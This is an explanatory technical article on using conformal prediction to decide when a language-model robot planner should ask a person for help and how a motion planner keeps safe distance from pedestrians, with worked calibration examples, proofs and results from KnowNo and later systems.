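# Conformal prediction for robot planning: when to ask for help and how to move safely

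## Background: prediction sets, coverage and robot planners

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of plausible answers. The set contains the right answer with a probability the user picks in advance. The user needs past cases with known right answers and has to assume that the next case resembles them in a precise statistical sense. The guarantee holds for any model, even an inaccurate one. Roboticists took up the method because robots increasingly act on the outputs of large neural networks, which come with unreliable confidence figures or none at all.

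Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, goes back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Its application to robots that plan with language models dates from 2023.

### Two decisions a robot has to make

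Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot to "put the bowl in the microwave" while two bowls stand on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The instruction does not rule out the metal bowl, which could damage the microwave or start a fire. This example comes from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a system named KnowNo. The robot has a language-model planner, a language or vision-language model that receives the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes the next step in words or code. A separate controller turns that step into motion. A robot that always executes the planner's most probable step will sometimes pick the wrong bowl, and the planner's stated confidence may be high even then. The robot could instead ask the person which bowl they meant, but that would interrupt them.

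This division between planner and controller is now common. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots run two models. One writes a high-level plan, and the other, a vision-language-action model, converts it into low-level commands. Google DeepMind says its series can automate chores with hundreds of steps, so a planner could choose wrongly at many points.

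A motion planner instead has to choose a path, such as for a self-driving car at a crossing or a service robot in a corridor, among people whose future positions it can only forecast. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) use a neural network to forecast each pedestrian's position at each coming time step from their positions so far. The planner then searches for controls that keep the robot far enough from the forecast positions. They use model predictive control, in which the robot executes only the first action of the plan, then observes the scene again and replans. But each forecast is a single point with no margin of error, so the planner has no principled way to decide how much distance is enough.

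Conformal prediction uses the same procedure for the bowl problem, which has a handful of possible answers, and the pedestrian problem, where the answer could be any point on a plane. Only the measure of a guess's error changes.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

That measure is the nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. Ren and colleagues use one minus the probability the planner gives a step, so a step with probability 0.9 scores 0.1. Lindemann and colleagues use the distance between the forecast position and the true one. The user then chooses a failure level ε, the error rate they will accept, and proceeds as follows.

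1. Fix the model and the score function.
2. Collect N further cases with known right answers, none of which played any part in training. These form the calibration set.
3. Compute the score of the right answer in each of the N cases.
4. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q.
5. In a new case, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep each candidate that scores at most q. The candidates that remain are the prediction set.

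Step 2 matters because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Scores from training cases would be too low, which would make q too low and cause the sets to miss the right answer too often. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe full conformal prediction, which avoids setting data aside. But it requires retraining the model once for every candidate answer, which is hardly practical for a large language model.

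An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take N = 20 kitchen scenarios and ε = 0.15, so that the target is 85 per cent. In each scenario a person has marked the right next step, and the planner's probabilities give these scores for the marked steps, already sorted:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.51, 0.58, 0.66, **0.72**, 0.81, 0.93

The rank is 21 × 0.85 = 17.85, rounded up to 18. The eighteenth score is 0.72, so q = 0.72, and a candidate stays in the set if the planner gives it a probability of at least 0.28. Suppose the robot is then told to "put the bowl in the microwave", and the planner divides its probability among four options.

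| Candidate step | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | 0.63 | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.09 | 0.91 | no |
| Something not listed here | 0.06 | 0.94 | no |

Two options remain in the set, so the robot has a reason to ask for help. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the planner might have given the first option 0.90, and the set would have contained only that option.

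The set can also be empty. If the four probabilities were 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, every score would exceed 0.72. KnowNo asks for help whenever the set does not contain exactly one step, so it also asks when the set is empty. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026), which studies agents that follow route instructions through buildings, instead adds the most probable action to an empty set. Adding an action cannot lower the chance that the set contains the right one.

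### Why the set contains the right answer

The proof assumes that the N calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, as when 21 recorded scenarios are shuffled, the first 20 are used for calibration, and the last is treated as new. Exchangeable cases need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two variables, each 0 or 1, that differ with probability 3/4, with both orders of the unequal pair equally likely. Knowing one value changes the probabilities for the other, but swapping the variables does not change their joint probability.

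Let S₁, …, S_N be the calibration scores and S_new the score of the right answer in the new case. S_new is not available to the robot, but the argument requires only that it exists.

- The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when S_new ≤ q, by the way step 5 builds the set.
- Suppose no two scores are equal. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, S_new ≤ q holds exactly when S_new ranks k-th or lower among all N+1 scores.
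- The same fixed function produces every score, so exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores, and S_new is equally likely to hold any of the N+1 ranks.
- The probability of coverage is therefore k/(N+1). Because k is at least (N+1)(1−ε), this is at least 1−ε.

Tied scores do not weaken the lower bound on coverage, because a tie at the threshold can only add candidates to the prediction set that a strict ranking would have excluded. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general case with a similar argument.

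In the example, coverage is 18/21, or about 0.857. The proof also shows why the rank formula uses N+1 instead of N: the new case is ranked together with the N calibration cases. Taking the 85 per cent point of the twenty calibration scores alone would give rank 17 and coverage of 17/21, or about 0.81, which is below the target. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(N+1). Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) state this bound alongside the lower one in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. With 400 calibration cases, the excess would be at most 1/401, or about 0.0025.

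Exchangeability is the one substantial assumption here, and a robot can easily violate it. A robot that takes several steps changes what it sees next, so its later decisions depend on its earlier ones. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore calls exchangeability less plausible in sequential settings. The usual remedy is to calibrate on whole episodes instead of single steps.

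### How many calibration cases the method needs

The rank k must not exceed N, or there is no k-th score to take. The condition ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ ≤ N holds exactly when (N+1)(1−ε) ≤ N, and rearranging gives ε(N+1) ≥ 1, or

N ≥ 1/ε − 1.

The user needs at least six cases for ε = 0.15, 19 for ε = 0.05 and 99 for ε = 0.01. With fewer cases, the convention is to set q to infinity. Every candidate then enters the set, so the guarantee holds trivially but is useless. A planner with several options would have to ask for help every time, and a motion planner would have to assume the pedestrian could be anywhere.

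With only the minimum number of examples, N = 19 at ε = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the nineteen scores, so a single unusual example determines the size of every later set. The minimum also rises when a user wants many statements to hold at once. Lindemann and colleagues split the failure level evenly over the time steps of a mission, so a 20-step mission with an overall ε of 0.05 has 0.0025 per step and needs at least 399 recorded trajectories. Such recordings are plentiful for pedestrians, but household tasks take more work because someone has to label the right step by hand. Ren and colleagues put the labour for 400 examples at about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

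### What a poor model costs

The 85 per cent coverage guarantee holds even if the planner's probabilities are nonsense, because the proof assumes only that the scores are exchangeable. A bad planner also does badly on the calibration cases, so their scores are high and q rises to match.

Less informative scores generally make the sets larger. In the extreme case, the scores are random noise unrelated to the right answer. Each candidate's score is then exchangeable with the calibration scores, so each candidate enters the set with probability 18/21 in the example above, and about 3.4 of four options remain on average. The set still contains the right answer at the promised rate, but it gives the robot almost no information about which option is right.

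Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) note in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that vision-language models are often overconfident when they judge a robot's candidate actions. This overconfidence can make the robot ask for help every time or never. Suppose a planner always gives one option a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. If its top option is wrong in four of the twenty calibration cases, four scores equal 0.99 and sixteen equal 0.03. The eighteenth score is then 0.99, so every option with a probability of 0.01 or more stays in the prediction set and the robot always asks. If the top option is wrong in only two cases, the eighteenth score is 0.03 and the robot always acts on its top option, even when that option is wrong. The method is still working as intended, because an error rate of about one in ten is within the 15 per cent the user allowed. The planner's probabilities follow the same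 pattern in every case, so they can't be used to identify its errors.

Ren and colleagues swapped the language model inside KnowNo, holding the target at 0.85, and found that the weaker model needed larger sets. Their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, chose the right step in 87 per cent of kitchen scenarios, with an average of 2.22 options per set and a request for help in 67 per cent of decisions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which showed a marked bias towards the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, also reached 87 per cent, but with 2.50 options per set and help in 86 per cent of decisions. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a planner of 2026 would need to ask, but the relation between model quality and set size does not depend on the models' age. Ren and colleagues also cite a theorem that, if the planner's probabilities were the true ones, keeping every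 option above a fixed threshold would give the smallest average set of any scheme with the same coverage.

### An average, not a promise about the case at hand

The probability in the guarantee is taken over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new case. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. It does not mean that the set for a particular instruction contains the right step with probability 0.85. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, find that some applied papers make this mistake when they describe the uncertainty as "personalized" or "individualized", and they compare the mistake to a common misreading of confidence intervals.

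This difference matters for a robot. Suppose half the instructions it hears are clear and half are ambiguous. Coverage of 100 per cent on the clear ones and 70 per cent on the ambiguous ones averages to 85 per cent, which satisfies the guarantee even though all the failures occur on the ambiguous ones, where a wrong guess is most likely to matter. Hullman and colleagues point out that coverage for every individual input is not attainable without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Coverage also depends on which scenarios are drawn for calibration. If twenty scenarios happened to be unusually easy, they would yield a low q, and the prediction sets would undercover for as long as the robot used it. Ren and colleagues therefore work with a stricter guarantee for one fixed calibration set.

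### From coverage to a claim about the robot

Hullman and colleagues stress that a prediction set does not indicate how credible each member is or specify how to choose among them. Every guarantee about a robot's behaviour therefore needs a rule for acting on the set and an argument that coverage implies success under that rule.

Ren and colleagues' language-model planner executes a step if it is the only one in the prediction set. Otherwise, it shows the set to a person, who picks the right step if it is there and halts the robot if it is not. If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step, the robot fails only when the set lacks the right step. Coverage limits the probability of that to ε, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 1−ε.

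The motion planner keeps the robot clear of every position in the prediction region. Suppose the eighteenth-smallest error among twenty recorded forecasts is 0.6 metres. Then, with probability at least 0.85, the pedestrian will be inside a disc of radius 0.6 metres around the forecast position. If the robot must stay 0.5 metres away from people, the planner keeps it at least 1.1 metres from the forecast position. Whenever the pedestrian is inside the disc, the true distance is at least 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 metres, by the triangle inequality, so the robot keeps the required distance at that moment with probability at least 0.85. Lindemann and colleagues must also assume that the robot's movements do not alter how the pedestrians walk.

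In each case, the guarantee about the robot depends on both coverage and a rule for acting, so it can fail even when coverage holds. In the kitchen trials with PaLM-2L, the robot chose the right step 87 per cent of the time, above the target of 85, but completed the task only 76 per cent of the time. The proof applies only if the robot successfully executes the steps it chooses.

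## Asking for help when more than one plan remains

Ren and colleagues presented KnowNo, the system behind the microwave example, at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2023. To their knowledge, nobody had applied conformal prediction to planning with a language model before. The method needs a short list of candidate steps with a score for each, and a language model supplies neither directly. It writes free text, and many different sentences can describe the same step. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning.

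### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

KnowNo avoids both problems by having the model answer a multiple-choice question about its own suggestions.

1. A prompt lists the objects in the scene, gives the person's instruction and shows a few worked examples from other scenes. The model writes four candidate next steps that differ in meaning.
2. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
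3. A new prompt asks which option is correct and requests a single letter. The model's probabilities for the five letters give the scores, which are one minus the probability, as before.
4. The options that score at most q form the prediction set. If only one remains, the robot executes it. Otherwise it asks a person.

In one published example, a Coke, a bottle of tea and a Pepsi are on a kitchen counter with two drawers, and a person says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model's four options are to pick up the Coke, put it in the top drawer, put it in the bottom drawer, or pick up the Pepsi. If both drawer options stay in the set, the robot asks which drawer the person meant. Simple rules or another prompt can turn the set into an ordinary question, so the robot doesn't have to read out the options. In a food-sorting task, it might ask "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

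Ren and colleagues also tried scoring each option by the probability of its whole sentence. On simulated tasks with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", the average set grew from 2.17 to 4.06 of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time instead of 79 per cent of the time.

The robot also has to ask for help when the only option left in the set is "an option not listed here", because it has nothing to execute. Under a literal reading of the published algorithm, the robot would act in this case because the set has only one element.

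### Four premises behind the success guarantee

KnowNo's guarantee is that the robot completes at least a fraction 1−ε of new scenarios. It rests on four premises:

1. New scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, in the sense of exchangeability.
2. The right step is among the four written options, or the fifth option stands for it.
3. The helper picks the right option whenever the set contains it, and names the missing step if the right option is the fifth.
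4. The robot can execute the step.

The first two premises guarantee coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct letter with probability at least 1−ε. If the last two also hold, the robot can fail only when the set lacks the correct letter, so it succeeds with probability at least 1−ε.

Exchangeability is the usual conformal assumption. The premise about the helper is that the person answers truthfully, as Ren and colleagues put it on the project's website. The other two premises concern the planner's list of options and the robot's physical execution, and both can fail in ordinary kitchens.

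### When the right step is missing from the list

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", ensures that some letter is always correct. In the Coke example, the prompt describes a top drawer and a middle drawer, but the model wrote an option about a bottom drawer. If the person wants the middle drawer, none of the four written steps is strictly right, so the fifth option is the correct answer.

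Whether this option enters the prediction set depends on the probability the model gives it. Suppose the right step is missing from the list in 10 per cent of scenarios, and the model gives the fifth option a probability of only 0.01 in each of them, so the correct letter scores 0.99. Suppose also that the correct letter scores below 0.9 in all the other scenarios, and that the calibration set is large. With ε = 0.15, the threshold lies below 0.9, so the set misses the correct letter in every scenario with a missing step. The guarantee still holds, because these misses account for only 10 of the 15 percentage points allowed. With ε = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.99. Every option with a probability of at least 0.01 then enters the set, so the robot asks for help in nearly every scenario.

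Tests outside robotics suggest that a probability this low is realistic for some models and tasks. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions about videos with "none of the above". The models gave this option a probability close to zero and picked a wrong answer almost as confidently as they would have picked the right one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that the result depends on which wrong answers are listed. Models selected "none of the above" in 93 to 100 per cent of cases when the wrong choices were random. With each dataset's own wrong choices, the rate was 79 to 88 per cent on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, but only 7 to 37 per cent on ECtHR, a dataset of human rights cases. A robot's planner writes its own options and tries to make them plausible, so its lists probably resemble the harder ones.

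The case is harder when the planner's description of the scene omits an object. Suppose a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, but the object detector misses the plastic one. The description then lists only a metal bowl, a sponge and an apple. When the person says "put the bowl in the microwave", only one listed object fits the request. The planner might give the metal bowl a probability of 0.93, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking.

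Calibration can account for such cases only if the calibration scenarios come from the same detector, including its misses, and the labeller looks at the real counter instead of the text. The label for this scenario is then "an option not listed here", and its high score counts towards the threshold. If the labeller works from the text, the label will be the metal bowl, and the error will not show up in the calibration data. Even with correct labels, the guarantee covers only the average over scenarios, so the robot may still act wrongly in this one.

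Ren and colleagues list the guarantee's assumption that the text fully describes the objects in the environment as part of their main limitation. Their detector often confused toy foods of similar dark colours, such as peanut butter and a meat patty. They changed the scenarios so that these items did not appear together, and the experiments therefore did not test the assumption in the cases where it was most likely to fail.

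*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calibrates uncertainty about what the camera shows separately from uncertainty about what to do, and has the robot look again when the first is too high. This should help with a bowl the robot sees poorly. Whether it would help with a bowl hidden behind a kettle is less clear, because the robot has no uncertain identification to check.

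### What the experiments found

The simulated experiments used a robot arm at a table with three blocks and three bowls. Ren and colleagues made the instructions ambiguous in three ways, set the target success rate at 0.85, and ran 200 trials for each method in each setting. KnowNo's success rate came closest to the target overall, but how much help it needed varied widely with the kind of ambiguity.

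| Kind of ambiguity | Example | Average set size | Help rate (decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | "receptacle" for a bowl | 1.18 | 18% |
| Spatial | "next to" without a side | 2.23 | 69% |
| Numeric | "a few blocks" | 2.17 | 79% |

The main comparison was with Simple Set, an uncalibrated rule that adds options from the most probable downwards until their total probability exceeds 1−ε. This would work if the planner's probabilities were accurate. At equal success rates, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, by as much as 24 per cent at some levels, and the advantage grew as the instructions became more ambiguous. A third method queried the model with 20 different prompts and counted its answers. It did well at moderate targets but needed twenty times as much computation. In some scenes the model never picked the right option in 20 tries, so that option had a probability of zero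 and a stricter target could not bring it into the set. Asking the model to list the plausible options worked worst, with 35 per cent success on the spatial tasks.

Ren and colleagues then ran two main experiments on real robots. In the sorting task, an arm put three toy foods on a blue or a green plate according to a simulated person's likes and dislikes. The prompt included only some of these preferences. They tested each method in 50 trials. Because sorting takes several steps, they calibrated on whole episodes. In the kitchen task, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away objects in an office kitchen. Its instructions included unsafe requests and sentences with unclear pronouns, such as a request to dispose of "it" when the counter held an apple and a bottle of water.

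| Task and rule | Target | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | tuned | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, never asks | none | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 67% of decisions |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 81% of decisions |
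| Kitchen, never asks | none | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |

"Tuned" means that Ren and colleagues first searched in simulation for the setting at which Simple Set matched KnowNo's plan success, which for sorting was a nominal target of 0.58. The table therefore compares how much help each rule needs at equal accuracy. This favours Simple Set, because a user would not know in advance that a target of 0.58 yields 76 per cent success. With a nominal target of 0.75, Simple Set asked for help in 87 per cent of steps.

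Asking clearly helps, since a robot that never asked chose the right plan in only 41 per cent of sorting trials. KnowNo interrupted the person in 46 of 50 trials and Simple Set in all 50, a modest reduction in interruptions from the user's point of view. With a help rate of 58 per cent per step, a robot making three independent decisions would interrupt the person at least once in 93 per cent of trials.

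Fifty trials are also too few to check the guarantee closely. If the true success rate were 0.75, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about six percentage points. In a smaller experiment with a two-armed robot, where every instruction was ambiguous, plans succeeded in 84 per cent of cases against a target of 85 per cent, and the robot asked for help in 92 per cent. On the real arms, it succeeded in nine of ten trials and asked for help in nine. These results fit the theory, but the proof supports the guarantee more strongly than the trials do.

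### Right plan, failed task

The kitchen robot met its target success rate for plans but not for completed tasks. Ren and colleagues put the success rate of its low-level control at around 86 per cent. If planning and execution errors are independent, multiplying this by the plan success rate of 0.87 gives an expected task success rate of about 0.75, which accounts for nearly the whole gap.

Even without assuming independence, we can bound the chance of success by adding the failure probabilities. If the set misses the right step with probability at most ε, and the robot fails to carry out a correctly chosen step with probability at most η, then it completes the task with probability at least 1 − ε − η. For the kitchen robot, this bound is 1 − 0.15 − 0.14 = 0.71. The conformal procedure controls ε but not η, which someone has to measure separately.

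Asking more questions is an inefficient way to make up for unreliable control. To complete 85 per cent of tasks with a controller that succeeds 86 per cent of the time, the robot would need the right plan in about 99 per cent of cases, so ε would have to fall from 0.15 to roughly 0.01. The prediction sets would grow, and the person would have to answer many more questions to offset dropped objects. If the controller succeeded less than 85 per cent of the time, no amount of help with planning would be enough to reach the target.

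In the sorting task, the robot chose the right plan in 38 of 50 trials and completed the task in 37. Ren and colleagues had made execution easy by using a segmentation model that gave precise object outlines and by putting clear tape on the doughnut, the waffle and some other items so that the suction gripper could hold them. In the kitchen, the robot used a learned control policy for most tasks. For some hard ones, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, it received the object locations and followed a script. The best-known example of the method therefore tested the choice between bowls, but not whether a robot could find and handle them unaided.

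### What "minimal help" means

Ren and colleagues want the robot to get enough help to reach the target, and no more than necessary. They base the claim of minimal help on the theorem about average set size mentioned earlier, from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). Adding an option to the set for some instruction increases the set's size by one and increases coverage in proportion to that option's true probability. The way to reach a coverage target with the smallest average set size is therefore to add the most probable options first, across all instructions, and stop once coverage is high enough. This amounts to using a single probability threshold for all instructions, and KnowNo's rule has the same form.

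The theorem no longer applies if the planner's probabilities are wrong. The threshold then admits options in the wrong order, and some other rule might reach the same coverage with smaller sets. Ren and colleagues suggest that large language models may approximate the true probabilities well, but GPT-3.5's bias towards certain letters shows that they do not always do so.

Even with perfect probabilities, the theorem only guarantees the smallest average number of options in the set. A person probably cares more about how often the robot interrupts, and the two goals can conflict. Suppose two thirds of instructions have two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and one third have four, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The target is 80 per cent.

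| Rule | Two-meaning instructions | Four-meaning instructions | Coverage | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep options above 0.25 | keep both, ask | keep one, act | 80% | 1.67 | 67% |
| Guess on easy cases, ask on hard ones | keep one, act | keep all four, ask | 80% | 2.00 | 33% |

The threshold rule produces the smallest sets on average, as the theorem guarantees, but it asks the person for help twice as often. It also acts without asking on exactly the instructions where its best guess is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

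In KnowNo's results, too, smaller sets did not lead to fewer requests for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen planner with a version of the same model tuned to follow instructions, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, but the help rate stayed at 67 per cent. The new model had mostly reduced sets of three or four options to smaller sets that still required the robot to ask. They list minimising the help rate itself as future work. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this problem for classifiers in general, with a score that balances average set size against the chance that a set has more than one element. It often cuts that chance by around 20 per cent for a small increase in average size.

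### Several right answers, or an empty set

"Bring me something to drink" has several acceptable answers if the counter holds a Red Bull, a Pepsi and a bottle of tea. KnowNo then requires only that the set contain at least one of them. During calibration, it scores each scenario by the acceptable option with the highest probability:

score = 1 − max p(y), over all acceptable options y.

This choice gives each scenario a single label, so the ordinary coverage proof applies to that label. In the drinks example, KnowNo's set contained only the tea, so the robot fetched it without asking for help.

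Yuan and colleagues want the set to contain every acceptable option, so they compute the score from the least probable acceptable option instead of the most probable one. If the tea, the Pepsi and the Red Bull are all acceptable and have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, KnowNo's score is 0.4 and theirs is 0.9. Higher scores raise the threshold and enlarge the sets, so the robot asks more often but is less likely to guess a preference the person has not stated.

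KnowNo's looser requirement makes sense when the person does not mind which option the robot chooses, but it also lets a lucky guess count as a success. In another kitchen scenario, the person said "Put the soda in the drawer" with a Sprite and a Coke on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo's set held one option, to put the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to want that, so the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the model's bias towards top drawers. Their scenarios made each drawer equally likely to be the goal, so the same guess should fail about half the time.

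At the other extreme, no option may score low enough to enter the set. With five letters, the most probable one has a probability of at least 0.2, so the set can be empty only if q is below 0.8. Sadinle and colleagues explain that empty sets tend to appear when the target coverage is low, when the classes are easy to tell apart, or when a case resembles none of the known classes. They suggest either filling the empty set with a standard classifier's best guess or gradually lowering the thresholds until no set is empty, which can reveal further ambiguous cases.

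KnowNo asks for help when the prediction set is empty, which means that even the most probable option fell below the threshold. Filling the set with the best guess would make the robot act on that option anyway. In the coverage proof, every empty set counts as a miss, so the robot will do better than the guarantee requires if the person can answer an open question such as "What should I do?"

### What later work kept and changed

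KnowNo's experiments used language models available in 2023, but its rule of acting on one option and asking about several is still used. Much of the later work tries to improve the probabilities the rule uses. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) adds a score for whether each action is possible and safe in the scene. In real-world tests, this cut the help rate by over 33 per cent at a success rate of 70 per cent. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes the planner so that calibration yields smaller prediction sets and fewer requests for help.

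In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) ran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on household tasks, with a target of 85 per cent, and examined which questions the robot asked. The sets contained the right step in 84.5 per cent of cases, and the robot asked for help in 77.5 per cent of all cases. But it asked for help with 51.3 per cent of the clear instructions, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3 per cent of the time. A robot can therefore have an overall success rate near the target and still judge poorly when to ask, because most of the successes come from the person's answers.

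Their remedy has the model retrieve similar worked examples and write out its reasoning before it picks a letter. With the same calibration, this reduced questions about clear instructions to 6.4 per cent and errors when acting alone to 21.6 per cent. When the model instead stated which options were valid, without conformal prediction, success rose to 96.5 per cent and errors when acting alone fell to 3.8 per cent. That version has no guarantee, but the guarantee evidently reduced performance on this dataset.

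*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder test made of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ by a few words, such as "pour it into a ceramic mug" and "pour it into a mug". With KnowNo and two other conformal methods, running on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models, the robot mostly either always asked for help or never did, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. On KnowNo's own, simpler tasks, the team measured 79 per cent success with the robot asking for help in 80 per cent of cases, which they consider consistent with the original results. The problem therefore seems to be how these models score longer and more varied instructions. Calibration alone cannot distinguish two instructions that receive the same scores.

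Other work has revisited these assumptions. *CPNav* (2026), a system that searches unfamiliar buildings for an object, has a theorem that explicitly assumes that a path to the goal exists among the candidate actions and that the robot executes actions reliably. Yuan and colleagues drop the assumption of perfect execution. Their options describe the predicted outcomes of motions the robot could make, and if the set contains only "none of the above", the robot requests physical correction instead of a clearer instruction. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold for requesting help on complete runs of the task. A dropped bowl then counts as a failure during calibration, as it would for the user, but every calibration case requires the robot to run the whole task.

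## Where a planner's confidence scores come from

Calibration sets the error rate, but how often the robot has to ask for help depends on the quality of the scores. A language model's scores can come from its output probabilities, its repeated answers to the same question, or a confidence number it generates directly.

### Why a whole sentence makes a poor score

Long plans score low because a plan's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model writes one at a time. If each token had a probability of 0.9, a five-token plan would score 0.59 and a fifteen-token plan would score 0.21, no matter how sensible the longer plan was.

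Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/k) Σ log pᵢ), for a plan of k tokens.

Both plans in the example have a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ren and colleagues tested this correction in their block-and-bowl simulation, and it did not help. With vague object names, the robot asked for help in 18 per cent of decisions when it used letters, 32 per cent with the raw sentence probability and 36 per cent with perplexity. With vague directions, the figures were 69, 82 and 88 per cent. Ren and colleagues suggest that besides removing the effect of length, the multiple-choice format may make the model's confidence more accurate.

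Wording causes a separate problem, because the model divides a step's probability among all the sentences that describe it. Suppose it gives putting a sponge in the top drawer a total of 0.6, spread evenly over four wordings, and the middle drawer 0.4, spread evenly over two. Each top-drawer sentence then gets 0.15 and each middle-drawer sentence gets 0.20, so the most probable sentence names the middle drawer even though the model favors the top drawer overall. Adding up all the wordings of each step would fix this, but nobody can list them all. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, call a likelihood score over every valid answer intractable for this reason.

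Letters remove both problems, because each is a single token and stands for one meaning. This works only if the options are distinct. In the Coke example, one option was "pick up the Coke" and another was putting it in a particular drawer. Picking it up is the beginning of putting it in the drawer, so a model could reasonably split its probability between the two.

### Letters have biases of their own

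A bias like GPT-3.5's preference for D and E makes the scores depend on the order of the options. Suppose a model would give the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.4 on content alone, but doubles the weight of option D. With the plastic bowl at D, its probability becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. With the metal bowl at D, the plastic bowl gets 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. If the plastic bowl is the right choice, its score, which is one minus its probability, is therefore 0.25 or 0.57 in the same kitchen, depending on the shuffle.

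Because KnowNo shuffles the options, the right step is equally likely to land on any letter. Coverage still holds, though the noise from shuffling tends to raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. If the calibration scenarios always listed the right step first and new scenarios did not, they would not be exchangeable. Averaging the probabilities over several orders would cancel much of the model's bias toward particular letters, but each additional order would require another model call.

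### When the model hides its token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token probabilities, but the provider of a hosted model decides whether users can see them. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) named Google's Bard as a model that gave end users almost no way to obtain them, whereas GPT-4 provided them. In August 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* still described methods that need only text as common choices for agents built on closed interfaces. A robot maker who changes provider may therefore lose KnowNo's score and need one of these text-only methods.

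| Source of the score | Model calls per decision | Ties | Zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 1 | rare | rare |
| Frequency over repeated samples | typically 10 to 50 | frequent | any option never drawn |
| Agreement across reworded prompts | 20 in KnowNo's tests | frequent | any option never chosen |
| Stated numbers | 1 | frequent, because of rounding | any option the model puts at 0 |

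These calls are in addition to the one that generates the options. All four sources keep the coverage guarantee if the robot computes the scores exactly the same way during calibration and in use. They differ in how large the prediction sets become.

### Counting repeated answers

The simplest substitute is to ask the model the same multiple-choice question M times, with some randomness in its output, and score each option as one minus its share of the answers. Su and colleagues show that estimating a probability this way takes many samples. An estimate within one percentage point, at 95 per cent confidence, requires (1.96 / (2 × 0.01))² = 9,604 samples. Twenty samples leave a margin of up to 22 points. A rough count may still be enough, because conformal prediction depends on how the scores rank, not on their exact values.

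Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, compared the spread of 20 sampled answers with token probabilities on six small open models. They scored how well each separated right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a general-knowledge exam, the samples averaged 0.673 and the token probabilities 0.661. Counting sampled answers therefore loses little, but neither source separated right from wrong answers well. Error rates stayed within the chosen ε.

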